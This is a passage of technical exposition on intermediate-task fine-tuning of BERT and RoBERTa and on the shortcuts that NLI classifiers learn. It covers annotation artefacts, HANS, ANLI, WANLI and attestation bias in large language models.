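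The control gave a different result with GPT, an early OpenAI model. Training GPT first to spot scrambled sentences raised its RTE score from 58.1 to 66.1, and training it first on MNLI instead raised the score to 67.9. A task with no premise and no inference therefore produced most of the gain. Phang and colleagues suggested that GPT needed training in classification of any kind. BERT had already learned in pretraining to make a yes-or-no judgement from the marker that opens its input, but GPT had never used its last position for classification. This explanation may be incomplete, because the scrambled-sentence task no longer helped when they dropped an auxiliary word-prediction objective from GPT's fine-tuning. GPT then scored 56.3 with the scrambled-sentence task, slightly below the 57.8 it scored with no intermediate training, and 70.4 with MNLI.

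### More data for the same task

RTE is the binary task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis. Merging MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into a single "not entailed" label gives the same task, with nearly 160 times as many training examples as RTE's 2,500. The 13-point gain may therefore be the expected result of adding data to a small dataset.

Several of the STILTs results fit this reading. After MNLI training, cutting RTE's training set from 2,500 pairs to 1,000 lowered BERT's score by only 0.7 points, as if the model had already learned most of the task. SNLI also raised the RTE score by 10.1 points, even though its premises are image captions, while no other task in the table gained more than 1.1 from either dataset. In one experiment with GPT, training on MNLI and RTE together raised the RTE score from 54.2 to 68.6, close to the 70.4 from training on them in sequence.

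GLUE also includes WNLI, which turns puzzles about what a pronoun refers to into entailment pairs. The models generally did no better than chance on it, so Phang and colleagues submitted the most frequent label for every example. WNLI is small and deliberately tricky, but it has the same format as MNLI, so a general gain in inference should have helped at least a little.

Still, transfer between entailment datasets had previously been difficult. RTE's texts come from news and Wikipedia, and different annotators labelled them under different rules. The LSTM that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI had failed on one of the same RTE challenges. A pretrained model could apply judgements learned from one group of annotators to another group's texts, though this transfer between datasets is a narrower achievement than transfer between abilities.

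### Lucky runs and failed runs

Fine-tuning the larger BERT on a small dataset gives erratic results that depend on the *random seed*, a number that fixes the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. For RTE, CoLA, MRPC and STS, Phang and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times and reported the run with the best development score, so they used the same examples to choose the run and to score it. RTE has only 277 development examples, so each accounts for 0.36 points of the score.

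The paper's tables show that the best score from 20 runs still depends partly on luck. One condition limited the target tasks to 5,000 training examples, which changes nothing for RTE because it has only half that many. Yet plain BERT's best RTE score was 74.0 in this condition and 70.0 in the main experiment.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on RTE 625 times, with every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders. The best run scored 77.3, so picking seeds can produce more than half of MNLI's apparent gain. But this took far more than 20 attempts, and the score with MNLI training, 83.4, is still six points higher. On CoLA, where every kind of intermediate training had lowered BERT's development score, the best of 625 runs scored 67.6, up from 62.1.

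Many runs also failed outright and ended near chance. Phang and colleagues noticed that MNLI training made such failures rarer and counted this as a second benefit of the method. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced most of the failures to a detail of BERT's training algorithm, a modified version of one called Adam. Adam keeps running averages of the recent slopes of the loss and of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each update. The averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and standard Adam corrects for this by multiplying the step size at update *t* by

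c(t) = √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

BERT's version of Adam left out the bias correction. At the tenth update the correction factor c is 0.153, so BERT's steps were about 6.5 times as large as standard Adam's. Three passes over RTE in batches of 32 take only 234 updates, and even at the last one the steps were 2.2 times as large. Without the correction, 48% of BERT's runs on RTE scored below 55%. Training on MNLI lasts for tens of thousands of updates, so c is close to 1 for nearly all of it.

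Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) reached a similar diagnosis at about the same time in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. In failed runs, the gradients almost vanished in the lower layers of the network, so those layers barely learned. Small datasets led to more failures mainly because models trained on them received fewer updates. When the researchers cut three datasets to 1,000 examples but kept the original number of updates, nearly all the extra failures disappeared.

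Part of MNLI's reputation may therefore have come from compensating for a fault in the training algorithm. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with the corrected algorithm. They averaged over 20 seeds instead of taking the best, and kept half of each development set aside for the final test. RTE still rose from 69.5 to 81.8, while training for longer without MNLI reached only 72.3, so the gain on RTE is real. On the other three tasks MNLI added a point or less, including 0.9 on CoLA, where it had previously lowered the score.

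### Yes-or-no questions from a search engine

A fairer test of transfer uses a target task that was not written as an entailment exercise. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs 16,000 yes-or-no questions, mostly from anonymised Google searches, with Wikipedia passages that answer them. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup, and the passage mentions that they reached the finals once and lost. The people who typed the questions wanted to know the answers and had not seen the passages. By the researchers' count, fewer than 40% of the questions can be answered just by recognising a paraphrase in the passage.

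BERT scored 76.7% on the BoolQ test set after training on BoolQ alone and 80.4% after training on MNLI and then BoolQ. Always answering "yes" gives 62.3%, and human annotators reach about 90%. With only 1,000 BoolQ training examples, training on MNLI first raised the score by nearly ten points.

Clark and colleagues used a smaller network, with no pretraining beyond its word vectors, to compare more sources of training data. It scored 69.6% on the development set when trained on BoolQ alone and 75.6% when trained on MNLI first. Starting with SNLI gave 73.2%, and starting with a task of matching questions to passages, which looks much more like BoolQ, gave 72.8%. Duplicate questions gave 71.3%, and a large set of school reading-comprehension questions lowered the score to 68.4%. The similarity between entailment and BoolQ evidently helped more than the shared format of questions and passages.

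They then removed one MNLI label at a time. Removing the neutral pairs lowered the smaller network's score by less than a point, but removing either the entailments or the contradictions lowered it by more than two and a half. BERT lost even more without the contradictions. Its development score was 78.1% without MNLI, 82.2% with all of it, and 78.4% with all but the contradictions. About 262,000 labelled pairs remained, so BERT should have kept most of the gain if it had only needed practice at classifying pairs of sentences.

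Clark and colleagues suggest that contradictions teach BERT something its pretraining didn't. BERT was pretrained on passages that belong together and passages that don't, but a passage that rules out an answer is different from an irrelevant one. Their result is good evidence that the content of the labels matters. It is weaker evidence that the model learns to reason, because a model can recognise many of MNLI's contradictions from crude cues such as negation. Of the development pairs that contain a negation, 48% are contradictions.

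Training on MNLI alone was not enough for the smaller network to answer BoolQ questions. When Clark and colleagues tested it on BoolQ without further training, it did no better than always answering "yes".

### A stronger model and 110 pairings

In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader study with RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained on more text. They trained a separate copy on each of 11 intermediate tasks, then fine-tuned each of these models on each of ten target tasks, for 110 pairings. They averaged each result over three runs.

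The table shows how RoBERTa's scores changed after training on seven of the 11 intermediate tasks, compared with no intermediate training. CosmosQA, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and in HellaSwag the model chooses which of four endings best continues a description. SciTail is an entailment dataset made from school science questions. MultiRC, one of the target tasks, has questions whose answers depend on several sentences of a passage.

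| Intermediate task | Average of ten targets | RTE | MultiRC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | +2.6 | +5.1 | +10.1 | +0.1 |
| HellaSwag | +2.0 | +4.8 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.9 | +3.4 | +7.9 | −1.6 |
| MNLI | +0.7 | +3.1 | +6.5 | −2.6 |
| SciTail | +0.2 | +3.4 | +2.6 | −2.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | −7.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 | −7.6 |
| SocialIQA | −7.9 | −4.3 | −10.6 | −7.8 |
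| *Score without intermediate training* | *78.2* | *83.5* | *47.4* | *74.0* |

Training on MNLI first raised RoBERTa's average score by only 0.7 points. RoBERTa scored 83.5 on RTE without this stage, about what BERT had scored with it. MNLI added another 3.1 points on RTE and 1.4 on BoolQ. RoBERTa's better pretraining had evidently supplied much of what BERT gained from MNLI.

CosmosQA and HellaSwag, each about a tenth of MNLI's size, prepared RoBERTa slightly better for RTE than MNLI did. RTE's development set has fewer than 300 examples, so a difference of two points could be chance, but these results show no sign that entailment data have a special advantage on an entailment task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that MNLI helps with RTE only by providing extra data for the same task. That idea fits the results for BERT, which had more to learn, but several kinds of training worked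 for RoBERTa.

The losses on CommonsenseQA suggest that the extra training stage can hurt performance, but they are hard to attribute to MNLI, because RoBERTa lost 1.6 points even when CommonsenseQA was also the intermediate task.

### Inference, easier fine-tuning or forgetting

Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that the best intermediate tasks require complex reasoning and inference. To find out which skills were responsible, they also fine-tuned every model on 25 *probing tasks*, each isolating one ability, such as telling whether two phrases refer to the same person. Models that did well on the probes for meaning tended to do well on the target tasks too, but performance on the probes for sentence length or tense was mostly unrelated to performance on the target tasks.

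SocialIQA is an exception, because it requires reasoning about people's motives and feelings but lowered the average by 7.9 points. The size of the intermediate dataset also had no consistent effect, as it might have if models were gradually learning a skill from it. Some of the strongest correlations were with probes that don't require the relevant kind of inference, such as detecting that a word in a sentence has been replaced at random. These probes closely resemble RoBERTa's pretraining task of predicting hidden words.

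That last pattern suggests forgetting. Training on a new task overwrites some of what a model learned in pretraining, and the more it loses, the worse it does on the next task. Pruksachatkun and colleagues raised this possibility after finding that two of these correlations came almost entirely from differences in how much harm the intermediate tasks did. Forgetting can explain why SocialIQA and duplicate questions were so damaging. It explains MNLI's results less well, because training on MNLI barely changed scores on most of these probes and raised the MultiRC score by 6.5 points, which forgetting can't account for.

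Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, challenged the idea that intermediate tasks help by teaching reasoning. HellaSwag had been one of the best intermediate tasks, but a language model wrote all its wrong endings, so a model trained on it may be able to recognise them without reading the description they are meant to continue. Chang and Lu trained RoBERTa on HellaSwag and then removed the descriptions from the development examples. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 65.0%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that RoBERTa had largely learned to spot machine-written text.

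They then built two intermediate tasks intended to contain no commonsense reasoning. One was HellaSwag with the descriptions removed from the training data as well. For the other, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half, used the language model GPT-2 to write three false second halves for each, and trained RoBERTa to pick the real one. They ran 36 combinations of seeds and training settings for every pairing. Both tasks helped about as much as the full HellaSwag, even on SocialIQA's questions and on entailment between medical notes. Training on only 2,000 examples of HellaSwag without descriptions gave a noticeable gain, though that is very few examples for learning a new skill.

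Chang and Lu suspect that RoBERTa already has most of the knowledge it needs after pretraining, and that the intermediate stage teaches it to gather the meaning of its input at the opening marker, where the output layer reads it. They call this an unverified hypothesis. One supporting result is that RoBERTa's accuracy on SocialIQA, without training on any SocialIQA examples, rose from 35.0% to 43.2% after the Wikipedia task and to 44.0% after the stripped version of HellaSwag.

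The choice of classification task mattered. When Chang and Lu made the false endings by shuffling words, or used CoLA's grammar judgements, the best score on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, fell by more than three points. BERT had also done worse after learning to spot scrambled sentences. Recognising a fluent but machine-written ending may require some sense of whether a text is coherent, while shuffled words are obvious from grammar alone. Chang and Lu concede that their two tasks might still involve some reasoning, depending on how it is defined.

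Their results undermine the assumption that when training on a reasoning task improves performance on other tasks, the improvement comes from reasoning. But they did not test MNLI as an intermediate task, and the BoolQ experiment suggests that BERT learns something specific from MNLI's contradictions. The two findings are compatible, since a model could learn from MNLI both to use its output layer better and to recognize when one text contradicts another. Recognizing contradictions is at least part of inference, but it seems to help only on tasks that require a judgment similar to MNLI's.

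### Results that change with the seed

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, tested 130 pairings of 13 intermediate tasks, including MNLI, with ten target tasks. They kept the weights of the language model T5 fixed and trained only a *soft prompt*, a set of 100 vectors placed before the input. For each pairing, they took the prompt trained on the intermediate task and trained it further on the target, using three seeds.

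Choosing an intermediate task at random raised the average score from 77.2 to 77.6. Using the best method for predicting a good one raised it to 78.1. These gains are about as small as MNLI's average effect on RoBERTa, although the model and training method were different.

The best intermediate task also changed with the seed. For COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the best task was answering reading-comprehension questions with one seed, rating sentence similarity with another and detecting duplicate questions with the third. The relative gain from the best task ranged from 8% to 27%. For CB, a small entailment dataset, the top three tasks often included question answering but included MNLI with only one seed. Some instability is unsurprising because COPA and CB have only 400 and 250 training examples, but intermediate training was supposed to help small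 datasets most. Lin and colleagues found that the type of task was generally a poor predictor of transfer.

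## HANS and the shortcuts that entailment classifiers learn

In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on SNLI and MNLI using only the hypotheses. A hypothesis can't be judged properly without its premise, so these classifiers should do no better than always guessing the most frequent label, which is right for 34% of SNLI's test pairs and 35% of MNLI's. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and two-word phrases, and got 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used InferSent's encoder and got 69.0% and 55.5%.

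Most of this success comes from *annotation artefacts*, which are patterns that result from how a dataset was written and make its labels predictable without the intended reasoning.

### Telltale words and the habits behind them

To write hypotheses quickly, many workers seem to have fallen back on a few easy methods.

| Label | Telltale words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least, some | Replace a detail with something vaguer, such as "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least" |
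| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail, reason or purpose that the premise leaves open |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny that anyone is there, put the person to sleep, or swap the dog for a cat |

Among the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, so a worker could use it without thinking much about the caption. Length is another clue, since half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments. The long ones are often neutral because workers made sentences neutral by adding to them.

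Gururangan and colleagues suspect that SNLI's instructions encouraged some of these habits. The instructions paired a sample caption about two dogs in a field with the entailment "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailments in the finished dataset. The sample neutral sentence added a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became typical of neutral hypotheses.

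Some hypothesis-only success comes from hypotheses that can be judged from general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets and beat the most frequent label on six. One of the six has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone who knows what an expert is can judge without a premise. On SICK, whose hypotheses came mostly from rules for rewriting existing sentences, the hypothesis-only model did no better than the most frequent label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two of the ten for which workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

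### How a high score can hide a lack of inference

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and a cue in the hypothesis reveals the label for 50 of them. A classifier that uses the cues and guesses among the three labels on the other 50 scores about 67%, the same as fastText on SNLI. Another model uses the same cues, makes the right inference on 30 of the remaining pairs and guesses on the last 20. It scores 50 + 30 + 6.7, or 86.7%. A model that ignored the cues and guessed on 20 pairs would need to make the right inference on the other 80 to get the same score.

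The two models score differently when the test set is split by whether the hypothesis gives away the label. Gururangan and colleagues called a pair "Easy" if fastText labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "Hard" if it did not. If the pairs are otherwise equally difficult, the model that ignores the cues scores 86.7% on both, while the model that uses them scores 93.3% on the Easy pairs and 73.3% on the Hard ones.

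DIIN, the best of the three networks that Gururangan and colleagues tested, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% on Easy pairs and 64.1% on Hard ones. The close match with the invented model doesn't prove that DIIN works in the same way. Hard pairs may also need more difficult inferences, and they probably include more wrong labels, since a mislabelled pair often has cues that point to a different label. But DIIN did much better on the Hard pairs than it would have by guessing, so it must have used the premises at least partly.

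Deleting the Easy pairs from the training data can create new artefacts. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them. Deletion can also remove useful examples, because some telltale words reflect real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

Another approach keeps the data and changes the training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts with a hypothesis-only model. Product-of-experts training multiplies that model's probability for each label by the main model's and computes the loss from the result. When the hypothesis-only model confidently predicts the correct label, the loss is already low, so the main model learns mostly from other pairs. This works only against cues that the hypothesis-only model can detect, and some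 shortcuts also involve the premise.

### Three shortcuts that use both sentences

Dasgupta and colleagues found that InferSent mostly predicted entailment when two sentences contained the same words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it.

| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
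|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made only of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
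| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise's grammar | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

Training on MNLI favors these rules because they usually give the right label. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so the lexical overlap rule is right 89% of the time. Just over half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning an exception for negation while keeping the rule. Only 72 pairs contradict the subsequence rule and 58 contradict the constituent rule, while over a thousand support each.

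HANS has 30,000 pairs, which McCoy and colleagues generated from 30 templates. Each heuristic has 10,000 pairs, half of them entailed and half not. The test merges neutral and contradiction into a single "non-entailment" label, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible. For example, doctors can visit lawyers and lawyers can visit doctors, so a model can't find the answer by judging how likely the hypothesis sounds.

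They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS.

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs | BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" to nearly every pair, which gave it an average of 55%. A model that guessed would have a similar average, but it would score about 50% in every cell. The older network ESIM scored at most 2% on the non-entailed pairs for any heuristic.

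Some of the sentences are also hard for people. "The senators paid in the office danced" doesn't entail "The senators paid in the office", but many readers have to reread it to see why. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists who had not seen the dataset averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were not making the same kind of error as BERT.

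BERT got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, for example by exchanging "the doctors" and "the lawyer". Yet other experiments had shown that BERT can match a verb with its subject, which requires telling the subject from the object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MNLI had not taught it to use that information for inference.

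### One hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 results came from one trained copy of BERT. In the follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed.

On MNLI's development set, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, however, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, averaging 28%. On sentences with subject and object swapped, they ranged from 0% to 66%, so the first BERT's score of zero was at the bottom of the range. Scores on non-entailed pairs for the other two heuristics varied less and were all low, with the best copies reaching 14% for subsequence and 24% for constituent.

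Training on MNLI therefore left it partly to chance whether BERT would learn to consider word order. So few training pairs contradict the lexical overlap rule that copies of BERT that follow it have nearly the same loss as copies that don't. Their MNLI scores are also almost tied, so choosing the copy with the best score would not help.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that did relatively well on lexical overlap and the copies that failed lie in separate *basins*. These are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Once a copy is in one basin, small updates are unlikely to move it to the other.

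### Adding examples that contradict the shortcut

MNLI may have too few counterexamples, so McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added some. They generated another 30,000 pairs from HANS's templates, none identical to a test pair, and mixed them into MNLI's 393,000. After training on the combined set, BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT could have done this by memorising the 30 templates. To check, the researchers ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of training and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

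| Template left out of training | Correct answer | Trained on MNLI | With the other HANS templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Premise about a secretary who admired a senator and saw an actor, hypothesis that the senator saw the actor | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| Clause after "unless" or "if" | Non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after "because" and similar words | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
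| Passive premise, roles swapped in the hypothesis | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| Passive premise, roles kept in the same order | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows show real transfer, since BERT rejected kinds of hypotheses that were not in the added data. The next two rows show the limits of that transfer. With both of these templates left out, BERT rejected nearly all clauses introduced by words like "because" and "unless", including "The banker ran", which does follow from "Because the banker ran". BERT had stopped accepting these clauses automatically, but it had not learned how "because" differs from "unless".

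In one experiment with passive sentences, the added data included only entailed examples, and BERT labelled all the withheld non-entailed ones as entailed. In another, the added data included only non-entailed passives, and BERT labelled all the entailed ones as non-entailed. It had apparently learned to associate the passive form itself with a label. The added data had removed one shortcut but created another, much as deleting contradictions that contain "no" would.

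McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, which use different words from HANS and a construction absent from it. Adding the HANS-like examples to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. Most HANS sentences are short, so BERT probably learned something about word order that it could apply only to sentences of similar length.

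### Hypotheses written to fool a model

Adding counterexamples by template works only for shortcuts that researchers have already identified. In adversarial collection, researchers pay people to find whatever the model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a short passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that a trained model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model.

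After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and asked workers to write examples it would misclassify. The three rounds produced the ANLI dataset, which has about 163,000 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs. The first round used the larger version of BERT, and the later rounds used RoBERTa. Verified errors fell from 18% of attempts in the first round to about 8% in the second and 9% in the third, although workers were allowed more attempts in the later rounds.

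The table shows how RoBERTa did before and after training on ANLI. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers converted to NLI. ANLI's test labels are balanced, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

| Training data | RoBERTa's input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | Both texts | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | Both texts | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
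| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

Training on ANLI and FEVER raised RoBERTa's scores by more than 20 points in every round. But in rounds two and three, a model that saw only the hypothesis did nearly as well. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that the tests were too hard for the models of the time. The hypothesis-only scores are well above chance, so ANLI's hypotheses contain artefacts, and these can account for most of RoBERTa's accuracy in the last two rounds. Round one is better evidence of inference, because seeing the passage raised accuracy by 24 points there.

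Results on other tests suggest that training on ANLI improved RoBERTa mainly on the kinds of examples the workers had written. About a third of the development examples in ANLI's first two rounds involve numbers, dates or ages. RoBERTa scored 62.1% on a separate test of numerical reasoning after training on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and 80.6% when ANLI was added. Its score on a test of negation barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%. On a test that adds irrelevant words to the hypothesis to reduce its overlap with the premise, its score fell from 67.9% to 67.4%.

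Adding ANLI to the training data did not weaken the HANS shortcuts either. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found in *WANLI* that RoBERTa scored 78.1% on HANS after training on MNLI alone and 77.9% after training on both MNLI and ANLI. A worker trying to fool a model can use a rare idiom or a difficult date, and has no particular reason to write HANS-style sentences, such as ones about doctors visiting lawyers.

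### Examples written by a model

Liu and colleagues wanted more varied examples than hurried crowd workers write, so they had a language model write the examples and people label them. They first trained RoBERTa on MNLI and found the pairs on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training. These "ambiguous" pairs tend to contradict the common shortcuts, which may be why a model's confidence takes longer to settle on them.

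For each ambiguous pair, they found the four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly. These often required a similar kind of reasoning even when the subjects differed. They then had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, continue the pattern from all five pairs. One original pair concerns parts with a 5% chance of being free of defects and a 95% chance of having one. GPT-3 wrote a new pair, "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

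The researchers kept the half of the output on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most during training. Two workers then labelled each pair and could correct its wording, though they revised only 3.5% of the final pairs. The resulting dataset, WANLI, has 107,885 pairs.

On all eight tests that Liu and colleagues took from other sources, RoBERTa did better after training on WANLI than after training on MNLI, which is four times as large.

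| Test | Number of labels | Trained on MNLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 2 | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| BIG-Bench entailment tasks | 2 | 64.7% | 85.2% |
| HANS | 2 | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| WNLI | 2 | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| ANLI | 3 | 32.4% | 41.1% |
| Hand-written diagnostic pairs | 3 | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| FEVER | 3 | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 62.3% | 64.2% |

Of the three remedies, WANLI has the strongest evidence of teaching something general, because its examples did not come from HANS's templates and its gains extend to tests with very different sources. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WANLI and MNLI combined, its HANS score dropped to 82.0%, apparently because the MNLI pairs reinforced the shortcut.

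However, the four largest gains are on tests with only two labels, where a model can score higher by answering "entailment" more or less readily, without getting better at recognizing it. Scores on the three-label tests rose by 2 to 9 points. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the parts of their method separately, so it is unclear whether the choice of examples, the variety of GPT-3's output or the filtering mattered most.

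WANLI has artefacts too, though weaker ones. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a label-balanced version of WANLI and 49.6% on the same amount of MNLI data. The words "not" and "no" still hint at the label. So do new ones such as "second" and "was", for no obvious reason, though they may reflect patterns in GPT-3's writing rather than in crowd workers' writing.

Pretraining affected HANS accuracy more than training on WANLI did. Trained on entailment data from MNLI alone, the smaller BERT averaged 55% on HANS and a larger RoBERTa averaged 78%. Both models saw the same few counterexamples, but RoBERTa learned more from them or relied more on what it had learned in pretraining.

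### Hypotheses that the model already believes

Large language models can label entailment pairs from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI. This should make them less dependent on the habits of those datasets' writers, but pretraining can lead them to ignore the premise for a different reason. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna and colleagues (2023) identified an *attestation bias*, in which models more often label a hypothesis as entailed if they already judge it to be true.

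They measured this bias by asking each model whether the hypothesis, by itself, is true, false or unknown, and whether the premise entails it. A link between the two answers is not enough to show a bias, because entailed hypotheses may be true more often. So they replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the governor of Texas", which entails that he is a politician from Texas, became "George Bush lives in Texas", which does not. The correct answer for the altered pairs is usually "no", although a manual check found that 9.6% of them were still entailments. The models wrongly answered "yes" more often for hypotheses they had labelled true.

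The effect resembles that of an annotation artefact, since the model judges the hypothesis without relying on the premise. But the cause is in pretraining, so a cleaner entailment dataset would not remove it. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried to work around the bias without further training. A model rewrote the premise as several alternatives that it treated as true, answered the corresponding entailment questions, and the answers were combined. The model's tendency to judge a hypothesis by whether it is true then causes fewer errors, because the premises are true as well.

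### Training on false but valid inferences

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to remove the bias by training models on inferences whose conclusions follow from their premises but are false. An *entailment graph* is a collection of rules that link one verb phrase to another. For example, if person X was assassinated in place Y, then X died in Y. Cheng and colleagues extracted such rules automatically from news articles by finding verb phrases that occur with the same names, assuming that these phrases describe the same event.

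Cheng and colleagues filled entailment rules with random names of the right type. One training pair has the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the hypothesis "Steve Jobs died in London". Both statements are false, but the premise entails the hypothesis, so a model that judges by familiarity gets the label wrong. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,500 entailed and 5,500 non-entailed pairs.

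The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model accepts hypotheses it treats as true and how often it accepts others, on pairs with random premises. Zero means no bias. In the middle column, the prompt's four examples included written reasoning about the premise, then the hypothesis, then their relation.

| Model | Original | With written reasoning | After training on entailment graphs |
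|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Training more than halved the bias in every model and reduced it more than written reasoning did. The fine-tuned models also became more accurate on ordinary entailment tests, including versions with randomly replaced names. These are open models from 2023 to early 2025, so the numbers may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

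A lower bias score shows that the models relied less on memory, but not what they used instead. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) identifies verb frequency as one replacement. In the entailment-graph data, the verb in an entailed hypothesis is on average almost six times as frequent in ordinary text as the verb in its premise. In the non-entailed pairs, the premise has the more frequent verb. MNLI has the same pattern, but it is much weaker. The automatic method used to build the entailment-graph data avoided the habits of human writers but still produced a strong cue.

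To test whether the models used this cue, the researchers split the Levy/Holt test into pairs where frequency predicts the correct label and pairs where it predicts the wrong one. They scored each model by the area under the curve, the percentage chance that the model rates a random entailed pair above a random non-entailed one, so guessing scores 50.

| Model | Frequency points the right way, before → after training | Frequency points the wrong way, before → after training |
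|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

The three smaller models gained between 7 and 18 points where frequency helps, but no model gained more than 2 points where it misleads, and two got slightly worse. A better general grasp of entailment should have raised both scores. The training seems to have shifted much of the models' reliance from familiar statements to common verbs.

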